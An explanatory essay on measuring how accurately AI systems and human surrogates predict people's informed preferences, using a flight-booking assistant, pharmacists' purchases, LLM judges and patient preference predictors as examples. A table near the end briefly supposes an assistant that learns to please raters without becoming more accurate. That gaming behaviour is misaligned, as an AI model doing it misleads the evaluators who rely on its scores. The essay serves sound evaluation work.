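Imputation assumes that informed and uninformed people with the same recorded characteristics have the same underlying tastes. If so, any difference between their choices comes from what they know. But people often learn about something because they already care about it, so the two groups' tastes may differ too.

Suppose there are 100 business travellers whose choices would not change if they knew the facts. Half of them hate late-night journeys and always choose the nearer airport, and the other half never choose it. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second look up where the cheap flight lands, 80% of the 50 informed travellers will choose the nearer airport, compared with 20% of the 50 uninformed ones. Imputation would then estimate that 80% of all the travellers would choose the nearer airport if informed, although the share would stay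 at 50%.

A post on the economics site Econlib uses reptiles as an example of the same point. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, but probably because they liked reptiles to begin with. The post suggests that this is less of a problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun.

A reappraisal of the voting research, using US election surveys from 1992 to 2008, suggests that it is a problem there too. The imputed changes lacked several patterns one would expect if information had caused them. The reappraisal concludes that the changes most likely reflect the psychological traits of people who become informed.

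The reappraisal also questions a test that Bartels used as evidence that information matters, which checked whether adding knowledge to the model improved its fit. The reappraisal replaced knowledge with the number of adults in the household, which should have little to do with how people vote for president. The fit still improved significantly in three of the five elections. An irrelevant variable should pass such a test about one time in twenty, so either the test is too lenient or household size reflects something the model leaves out. A better fit is therefore poor evidence that knowledge affects votes, though it may still do so.

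The reappraisal also changed people's values in the model, namely their egalitarianism and authoritarianism, and compared the resulting vote predictions with those for a fully informed electorate. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in nine of twelve cases. The two sets of predictions may still have differed, since wide intervals overlap easily, but the survey data were not enough to clearly distinguish a better-informed electorate from one with different values.

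One response would be to hold people's values fixed when imputing, as the models already do with age and income. This makes sense if people's values lead them to learn about politics, since the estimated effect of knowledge would otherwise include the effect of values. But if knowledge shapes values, holding them fixed removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. Ahlstrom-Vij worries about this second possibility, arguing that authoritarian predispositions may be innate but that early learning affects whether they develop. The reappraisal treats these values as more basic than political knowledge and likely to form before it.

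Learning when the last train leaves is unlikely to change how much the traveller values a night's sleep, so an evaluator who can measure that taste should hold it fixed.

### What pharmacists buy

The assumption is easier to defend when people become informed for reasons unrelated to the choice. People rarely become pharmacists because they prefer cheaper aspirin, so *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) uses experts' purchases to estimate what other people would buy if they knew more.

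Shoppers often pay extra for a nationally advertised brand when the store brand is physically the same. The store brand can cost as little as a third of the price, according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). When buying headache remedies, the average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists chose it 9%. If everyone bought as pharmacists do, the national brands would lose about two-thirds of these purchases.

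Bronnenberg and colleagues made a similar comparison for basic foods such as salt and sugar. National brands' share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among demographically similar non-chefs. The researchers then extended the analysis to 50 categories of health product and 241 of food and drink. Their results suggest that misinformation and related mistakes explain a sizeable share of the extra that people pay for branded health products, but much less for most food and drink.

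Pharmacists may still differ from other shoppers in ways unrelated to their knowledge of the ingredients. For example, they might get staff discounts on store brands or feel less need for a familiar name when they are ill. The remaining 9% is also hard to interpret, because a pharmacist who buys the national brand may have made a mistake or may like the coating on the tablets.

Economists have since used dietitians as a similar benchmark for sugary drinks. That case is harder, because someone who knows all about sugar may still drink more than she thinks she should. Her purchases would then be informed but might not match what she would choose on reflection.

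### Checking for hidden differences

The most direct way to check imputation is to tell a random sample of uninformed people the facts. In the example of the 100 business travellers, imputation predicts that 80% of the uninformed ones would then choose the nearer airport. If the share stays at 20%, the whole gap is due to tastes. However, experiments have not settled how far facts change political opinions. Gilens found that giving people specific facts changed their opinions, but he applied imputation to his experimental groups, and studies with more conventional analyses have challenged his result.

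An evaluator who can't inform anyone can use existing data to look for hidden differences between informed and uninformed people, for example by comparing choices that the facts could not affect. If informed business travellers also pay for extra legroom more often than uninformed ones, they probably care more about comfort, which could explain part of their preference for the nearer airport. If both groups buy extra legroom equally often, that is weak evidence that they care about comfort equally.

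She can also look for people who learned the facts by accident, such as passengers whose flight was once diverted to the remote airport. They did not seek out the facts, so their tastes are more likely to be typical. But because they spent a night there, they may also know things that are not on the list of facts.

Finally, she can add and remove characteristics to see how much the estimate changes. Suppose the informed share falls from 80% to 60% when she adds how often people travel. It might fall further if she could measure something else, such as how lightly they sleep. Even a stable estimate could be wrong, because every version of the model might leave out the same taste.

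### Is there a preference beneath the mistakes?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question whether there is always a fact about what a person would want if informed. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on with better reasoning. They call this "preference purification", and argue that these economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how this agent thinks or why anyone should believe it exists.

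One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said whether they would sell it for the same amounts, and their median valuation was $7.12. Everyone could leave with either a mug or money, so already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

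In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Again, nothing about the snacks shows whether a worker truly preferred an apple or a Mars bar. More facts would not help, because the workers already knew what both were like.

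Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers often fail to find the cheapest tariff because the tariffs are complicated. It is reasonable to assume that people would rather pay less here, because the options differ only in price and can be ranked without relying on anyone's opinion. Headache remedies with identical ingredients are close to this case, which helps make the pharmacists a convincing benchmark. The choice between the two flights is different, because how many euros a night's sleep is worth depends only on the traveller.

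Fumagalli sets out the objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are attitudes that people actually have, there is no psychological evidence for them. If they are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with the person's welfare. He replies that accurate information and reasonable consistency are enough to make a preference informed, whatever mental process produced it, so no inner agent is required. He also argues that such preferences bear on welfare because acting on them tends to leave people better off. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance, can end up paying for a series of swaps that brings her back to where she started.

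To show how this can work, Fumagalli points to an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, in which one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on irrelevant features of the situation, the approach doesn't rank the options unless she has demonstrably misunderstood them. For a student who would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the mug is better than $2 and $10 is better than the mug, but the approach doesn't rank the mug against $5.

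This reply works for an evaluator if she accepts the gaps. Imputation does not need an inner agent either, since it uses the choices of real people who know more. But defaults still affect those people's choices. In the earlier example, 85% of informed travellers took the nearer flight when the assistant had reserved it, and 55% took it when the assistant had reserved the cheap one. Imputation would give either figure, depending on which reservations the records came from. The evaluator should report both, and should not mark a system wrong about a traveller whose choice depends on which flight the assistant reserved.

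### From a group to a person

Even a perfect imputation gives only the share of a group who would choose something if informed. That is often enough in politics, because everyone has to live under the same policy. But shoppers buy different things, as Econlib points out, and some would not change their minds however much they knew. The differences a statistician puts in the error term may be people's own preferences.

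Suppose imputation correctly estimates that 80 of 100 business travellers would choose the nearer airport if informed. A system predicts that choice for 80 of them and the cheap flight for the other 20. Its predictions match the group's rate, but they could be right for everyone or wrong for as many as 40 people. They would be wrong for 40 if, once informed, all 20 travellers predicted to take the cheap flight would choose the nearer airport and 20 of the other 80 would choose the cheap flight.

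The rate is more useful for finding biased systems. If another system predicts the nearer airport for only 50 of the 100, it must be wrong about at least 30. An evaluator can repeat this check for smaller groups, such as business travellers over 60, as long as each contains enough informed people.

Bartels's results suggest that individual predictions can be quite uncertain. He found that actual votes were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. If actual votes were also ten percentage points from the informed votes, the informed probabilities were typically about 20 points from 50%, so the model would have given the likelier candidate only about a 70% chance of getting a typical voter's vote, even with full information.

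A method by the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk does give an answer for each person. They compared voters' own party loyalties, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance with what the candidates offered, and found that about 70% had voted for the best match. But Bartels objects that the method takes those loyalties and opinions as given, although they may rest on mistakes too. An evaluator could similarly ask the traveller how much she would pay to avoid a night in a terminal, then work out which flight suits her. If she has never spent a night in one, though, her answer may be little more than a guess.

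## Calculating a system's accuracy from imperfect measures

An evaluator will usually know the informed choices of a few hundred people and have cheap proxy answers from thousands more. She can use the proxy answers to estimate the system's accuracy if she knows how often they are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong about the same people as the system.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose an assistant predicts whether each of 1,000 travellers would pay €50 more for the nearer airport if she knew about the distance and the last train. The proxy is her reply to a message sent after booking, which explains these facts and asks which flight she would have wanted. Some travellers skim the message and others defend the booking they already have, so the replies are sometimes wrong.

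Let a be the probability that the assistant is right and q the probability that the proxy is right. With only two flights to choose from, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With a = 0.85 and q = 0.8, agreement is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. An evaluator who took 71% as the assistant's accuracy would be 14 points too low. Solving for a gives

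a = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

and (0.71 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 recovers 0.85.

The evaluator has to estimate q from people whose informed choices she knows, and small errors in q matter. With 100 such people, the margin of error on q is about 8 points. The same 71% agreement means that the assistant is right 98% of the time if q is really 0.72, but 78% of the time if q is 0.88. A weak proxy makes the accuracy estimate even less precise. With q = 0.55, she divides by 0.1, which makes sampling error ten times larger, so even 1,000 answers leave a margin of about 31 points.

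Some proxies miss errors far more often than they raise false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores that come from an AI judge. Let s be the share of wrong predictions that lead to a report of regret, and f the share of right predictions that do. Then

error rate = (report rate − f) / (s − f)

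In the earlier regret example, s was 21%, f was 5% and the report rate was 8.2%, which gives (0.082 − 0.05) / 0.16 = 20%, the true error rate. But if the evaluator had put f at 4%, she would have estimated an error rate of 25%, and with f at 6%, she would have estimated 15%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out this instability, and also that using the same s and f for a second system assumes that they stay the same. They would change if the second system hid the other flights. In the earlier example, hiding them cut the report rate to 4.8%, and the old values of s and f would then give an error rate of about −1%. An evaluator might round that to zero and treat it as a good result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that missed most kinds of failure in a transaction agent, and similarly concludes that a reported failure rate near zero gives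 almost no information about the true rate.

If the 100 travellers with known informed choices are a random sample, the evaluator can skip the formula and score the assistant on them directly. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is 7 points. She can then use the proxy answers to refine the result. Suppose the assistant is right about 82 of the 100, and agrees with the proxy on 66 of them but on 71% of all the travellers. The sample was probably a little harder than average, so she raises the 82% by a fraction of the 5-point gap. The best fraction here is about 0.37, which gives 84%.

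This method, called PPI++, works even when the assistant and the proxy make the same mistakes. But with q = 0.8, even unlimited proxy answers improve precision only as much as informing another 29 travellers would.

### When the errors are shared

The agreement formula fails if the developers trained the assistant on the proxy. The assistant could learn to reproduce every follow-up answer, including the 20% that are wrong. Agreement would then be 100%, but the assistant would be right only 80% of the time. In this extreme case the formula gives an accuracy of 133%, so the evaluator would at least notice a problem.

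Partial copying is harder to spot. Suppose the assistant and the proxy are each wrong about 200 of the 1,000 travellers, and 100 of these are the same people. They agree on 800 travellers, 700 because both are right and 100 because both are wrong. The formula then gives the assistant an accuracy of 100%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

Even without assuming independence, the evaluator can use the agreement rate to bound the assistant's accuracy. The two can differ by at most the proxy's error rate, because whenever the proxy is right, the assistant is right only if it agrees. With 71% agreement and a proxy that is wrong 20% of the time, the assistant's accuracy is between 51% and 91%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds like these for medical tests and shows how to narrow them by assuming, for example, that two tests tend to make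 the same mistakes.

A system and a proxy can also make the same errors when the system was not trained on the proxy, especially if the proxy is another language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

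Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For those three judges, ρ was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. For ten judges based on smaller models, ρ was only 0.21, so they were worth 3.5. Adding judges does not necessarily help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

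Human proxies share errors because the same missing fact can affect all of them. A traveller who never finds out about the nearer airport gives a thumbs-up, keeps her ticket and later reports no regret. All three responses reflect the same gap in her knowledge, so an evaluator who treats them as independent confirmations overestimates the evidence that the system was right.

### People who don't repeat their answers

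Even informed people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose informed travellers answer a question twice, two weeks apart, and 80% give the same answer both times. An assistant that matches 72% of the first answers is better than it looks, because the travellers' own second answers match only 80% of them. Researchers often treat this 80% as the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, and divide the assistant's accuracy by it, which gives 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9.

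*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. A language model used the interviews and surveys to predict each person's answers to other questions about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. The model's predictions matched 72.8% of those answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.92.

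Giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%, which would score 0.75 by the same method, so the model's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, which is a fairer measure.

Normalised scores are also easy to misread. An earlier version of the research became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was 85% of people's own consistency, so the raw agreement was nearer 68%.

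Dividing by 0.8 assumes that no predictor could do better than people's own repeat rate. For a question with two options, this is true only if each person either always gives the same answer or answers at random. Suppose 60% of travellers always give the same answer and the other 40% answer at random. The second group repeat themselves half the time, so the overall repeat rate is 80%, and the best possible predictor is also right 80% of the time.

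Suppose instead that every traveller has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability r each time. A traveller then repeats her answer with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.8 when r is about 0.89. A system that knew her stable preference would match any one of her answers 89% of the time, more often than her own answers match each other, because only her answer would contain noise. The assistant's 72% agreement is 0.81 of that 89% ceiling. If we treat her single answer as a proxy with q = 0.89, the agreement formula gives the assistant an accuracy of 78% about stable preferences.

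With an 80% repeat rate, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%, so 0.9 is the most favorable reading of the score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) draws the same distinction for ratings, between the consistency of a typical person and that of an ideal predictor. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the ceiling for correlations as the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of up to 0.8.

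All these corrections treat a changed answer as noise, but a traveller who has had a bad night in a terminal since the first question may have changed her mind. One who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the ceiling look too high. People must also have the same facts both times, because informed choices may be more or less consistent than uninformed ones.

### Errors that leave no record

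So far, the evaluator has had an answer to compare with each prediction. In ordinary use, she often gets one only when the system's own action produces it. Statisticians call such answers selective labels. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if the judge releases him. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied a version of the problem since the 1980s, because doctors give the definitive test to only some patients. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a system accepts only applicants of one type, all of whom succeed, so its records never contain a failure.

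Suppose the flight assistant handles 10,000 bookings. It mentions the airport to 2,000 travellers and silently books the cheap flight for the other 8,000, because it predicts that they would want it anyway. The 2,000 make informed choices, which show that the assistant's recorded predictions were wrong for 200 of them, so its visible accuracy is 90%. The assistant is also wrong for 1,300 of the 8,000, but these travellers never learn the facts, so they never contradict it. Its true accuracy is 85%, and 1,300 of its 1,500 errors are silent.

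Giving more weight to the informed travellers who most resemble the silent group may not fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard adjustments often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. For example, if the assistant never mentions the airport to students, there are no informed students for the evaluator to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a definite answer only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed and that, within each kind, whether a case is observed is unrelated to its outcome.

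Random audits make both assumptions true. The evaluator picks 400 of the 8,000 silent bookings at random, tells those travellers the facts before the ticket is final, and lets them choose. She should find about 65 errors, which implies roughly 1,300 among the 8,000, give or take 290. She can audit expensive trips more often if she weights each error by the audit rate for that kind of trip. An error counts as five if she audits one in five such trips, and as fifty if she audits one in fifty.

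At two minutes each, 400 audits take about 13 hours of travellers' time, which the assistant was supposed to save. An audit also tells the traveller about the airport, so her later bookings no longer show what an uninformed person would do.

Still, telling someone about a train does little harm compared with audits in other fields. To run an audit, a court would have to release defendants whom a judge wanted to detain. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) therefore includes the harm from decisions made in order to learn in its total for harm. Where an audit would be unacceptable, evaluators may have to use expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, because treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient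 would have recovered. It scores patients with known outcomes separately from those for whom experts had to guess.

### Relatives who decide for patients

Medicine has the longest experience of checking predictions about what someone would want. When a patient cannot make decisions, a relative often has to choose what the patient would have chosen, under a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer, and accuracy applies only to the first.

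An unconscious patient can't confirm the prediction, so researchers put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes one in which a stroke leaves the person in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, with little hope of waking. The person being asked says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and a relative separately guesses her answer.

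The same three researchers had reviewed such studies a year earlier. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) covered 16 studies with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates, most of them relatives, were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

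Higher agreement does not necessarily mean that surrogates understand patients better. *Informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 76.5% of the time overall, and 96% of the time in a scenario that offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But in that scenario 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would, so pairing patients and surrogates at random would have given 95% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused the drug.

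Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why both figures are well above 68%.

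Patients also change their answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites an older review in which about 30% of patients did. If that means patients repeat their answers 70% of the time, dividing surrogates' measured accuracy of 0.68 by 0.7 would give them a score of 0.97, implying that they could hardly improve. But if patients' preferences are stable and only their answers are noisy, surrogates would be right about 78% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

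More recent research found even more change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Studies with more frequent assessments found more patients who changed, which Murali and colleagues take as a sign of how fluid these preferences are.

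However, noise alone would produce that pattern. If everyone reports a stable preference correctly 90% of the time, 18% of people will appear to change their preference when asked twice, and 41% when asked five times. Better evidence of real change comes from three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. These patients' first answers may not have reflected informed preferences, so a relative who predicted those answers correctly could still have been wrong about what the patient would want if informed.

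### Software that predicts patients' wishes

In 2014, the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would estimate a patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three such predictors on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The first used demographic data, the second used information likely to appear in medical records, and the third used richer personal data. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than that person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. How much of that accuracy comes from knowledge of the individual depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, for example, always predicting "yes" would be right 65% of the time.

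A newer proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts or medical records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend it against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They cite the 85% figure from research on simulated survey answers as evidence that such models can be accurate, but describe it as plain accuracy. Converted to raw agreement, it is close to the 68% that relatives achieve, although on easier and very different questions.

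The National University of Singapore is developing a patient preference predictor that learns a person's priorities from structured scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement is most informative if people answer before they see the system's suggestion, because otherwise they may simply approve it.

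Language models do not always make good use of personal data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing models 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney improved their predictions of that person's other choices little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time. Park and colleagues also found that two-hour interviews did not help a language model predict what people did in economic games with real money. Its average error was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. This is discouraging for a booking assistant, which also has to predict how people spend money.

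Some objections to these predictors would remain even if they were accurate. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), basing decisions on group statistics threatens a patient's autonomy because those decisions should reflect her own values. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a prediction from personal data is not an expression of the patient's will. A patient who writes down in advance which treatments she would refuse is making a decision, and a correct guess lacks that authority. Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help more people write such instructions. Similarly, if the traveller, knowing the facts, has told the flight assistant never to choose an airport without a train, it should follow her instruction even if it predicts that she would make an exception.

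*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these records could reproduce the effects of that mistrust as if they were informed preferences, and a good average score could hide the errors.

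Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate these predictions. A patient may die without regaining the ability to answer, and one who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. They suggest, for instance, studying people who are about to lose that ability and comparing predictions from earlier data with what those people say shortly before losing it and after recovering. Travellers are much easier to study because most of them can answer before the plane leaves.

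### An evaluation plan for the flight assistant

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 bookings a month in which the cheapest flight lands at the remote airport. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. List the facts before launch: the distance, the last train and the night bus. Someone outside the company writes the disclosure and revises it until nearly all test readers pass a short quiz.
2. Have the assistant record, for every booking, the probability that the traveller would choose the nearer airport if informed, and whether it plans to mention the airport. It does this before the lottery.
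3. Pick 600 bookings by lottery. The first 300 travellers see the facts and both flights side by side before the assistant reserves anything. Their choices are the ground truth for scoring the predictions, by accuracy and by Brier score.
4. Give the other 300 the usual service and ask them to rate it. If they have not yet heard the facts, tell them after the rating. Then let all 300 switch flights free of charge, which shows how often people approve of a booking that they would change if informed.
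5. Two weeks later, show 150 of the first group the same facts and ask them to choose again.
6. After the trips, ask travellers about regret and record any cancellations. Send a random sample of the unaudited travellers the follow-up message about the facts soon after booking, while they still don't know how the trip will go.

Suppose the assistant is right about 255 of the first 300 travellers, or 85%, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. If 210 of them chose the nearer airport, predicting that choice for everyone would have been right 70% of the time. The assistant's higher accuracy shows that it has learned something about individuals. It was wrong about 39 of the 240 travellers to whom it had planned to say nothing, and about 6 of the other 60.

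If 86% of the travellers who are asked again repeat their choice, the noise ceiling is between 86% and 92%. The assistant's accuracy is already close to that ceiling, so better predictions would prevent few errors. The developers would gain more by having the assistant mention the airport more often, starting with the travellers whose choices it is least certain about.

The measures will sometimes disagree, and the way they disagree can help to show why:

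| What the evaluator sees | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings but low accuracy in the first group | Travellers don't know what they missed | Mention the airport more often |
| High accuracy but frequent regret | Bad luck, or an important fact missing from the list | Check whether regret is concentrated among people who missed the train |
| The second group keeps more cheap flights than the first group chooses | The existing reservation sways people | Use the first group's choices |
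| An update improves ratings but not accuracy | The assistant has learned to please raters | Estimate the proxies' error rates again |
| Low accuracy and a low repeat rate | Many travellers have no firm preference | Ask instead of predicting |

When the measures conflict over accuracy, the evaluator should rely on the first group, because those travellers knew the facts, had no booking to defend and had not yet seen the outcome. Between audits, the measures that are easier to collect can signal a possible drop in accuracy. If agreement with the follow-up answers falls from 71% to 65%, the formula implies that accuracy has fallen from 85% to 75%. But the follow-up answers may instead have become less reliable, perhaps because more people are skimming the message. Informing another 300 randomly chosen travellers before they book would show which explanation is right.
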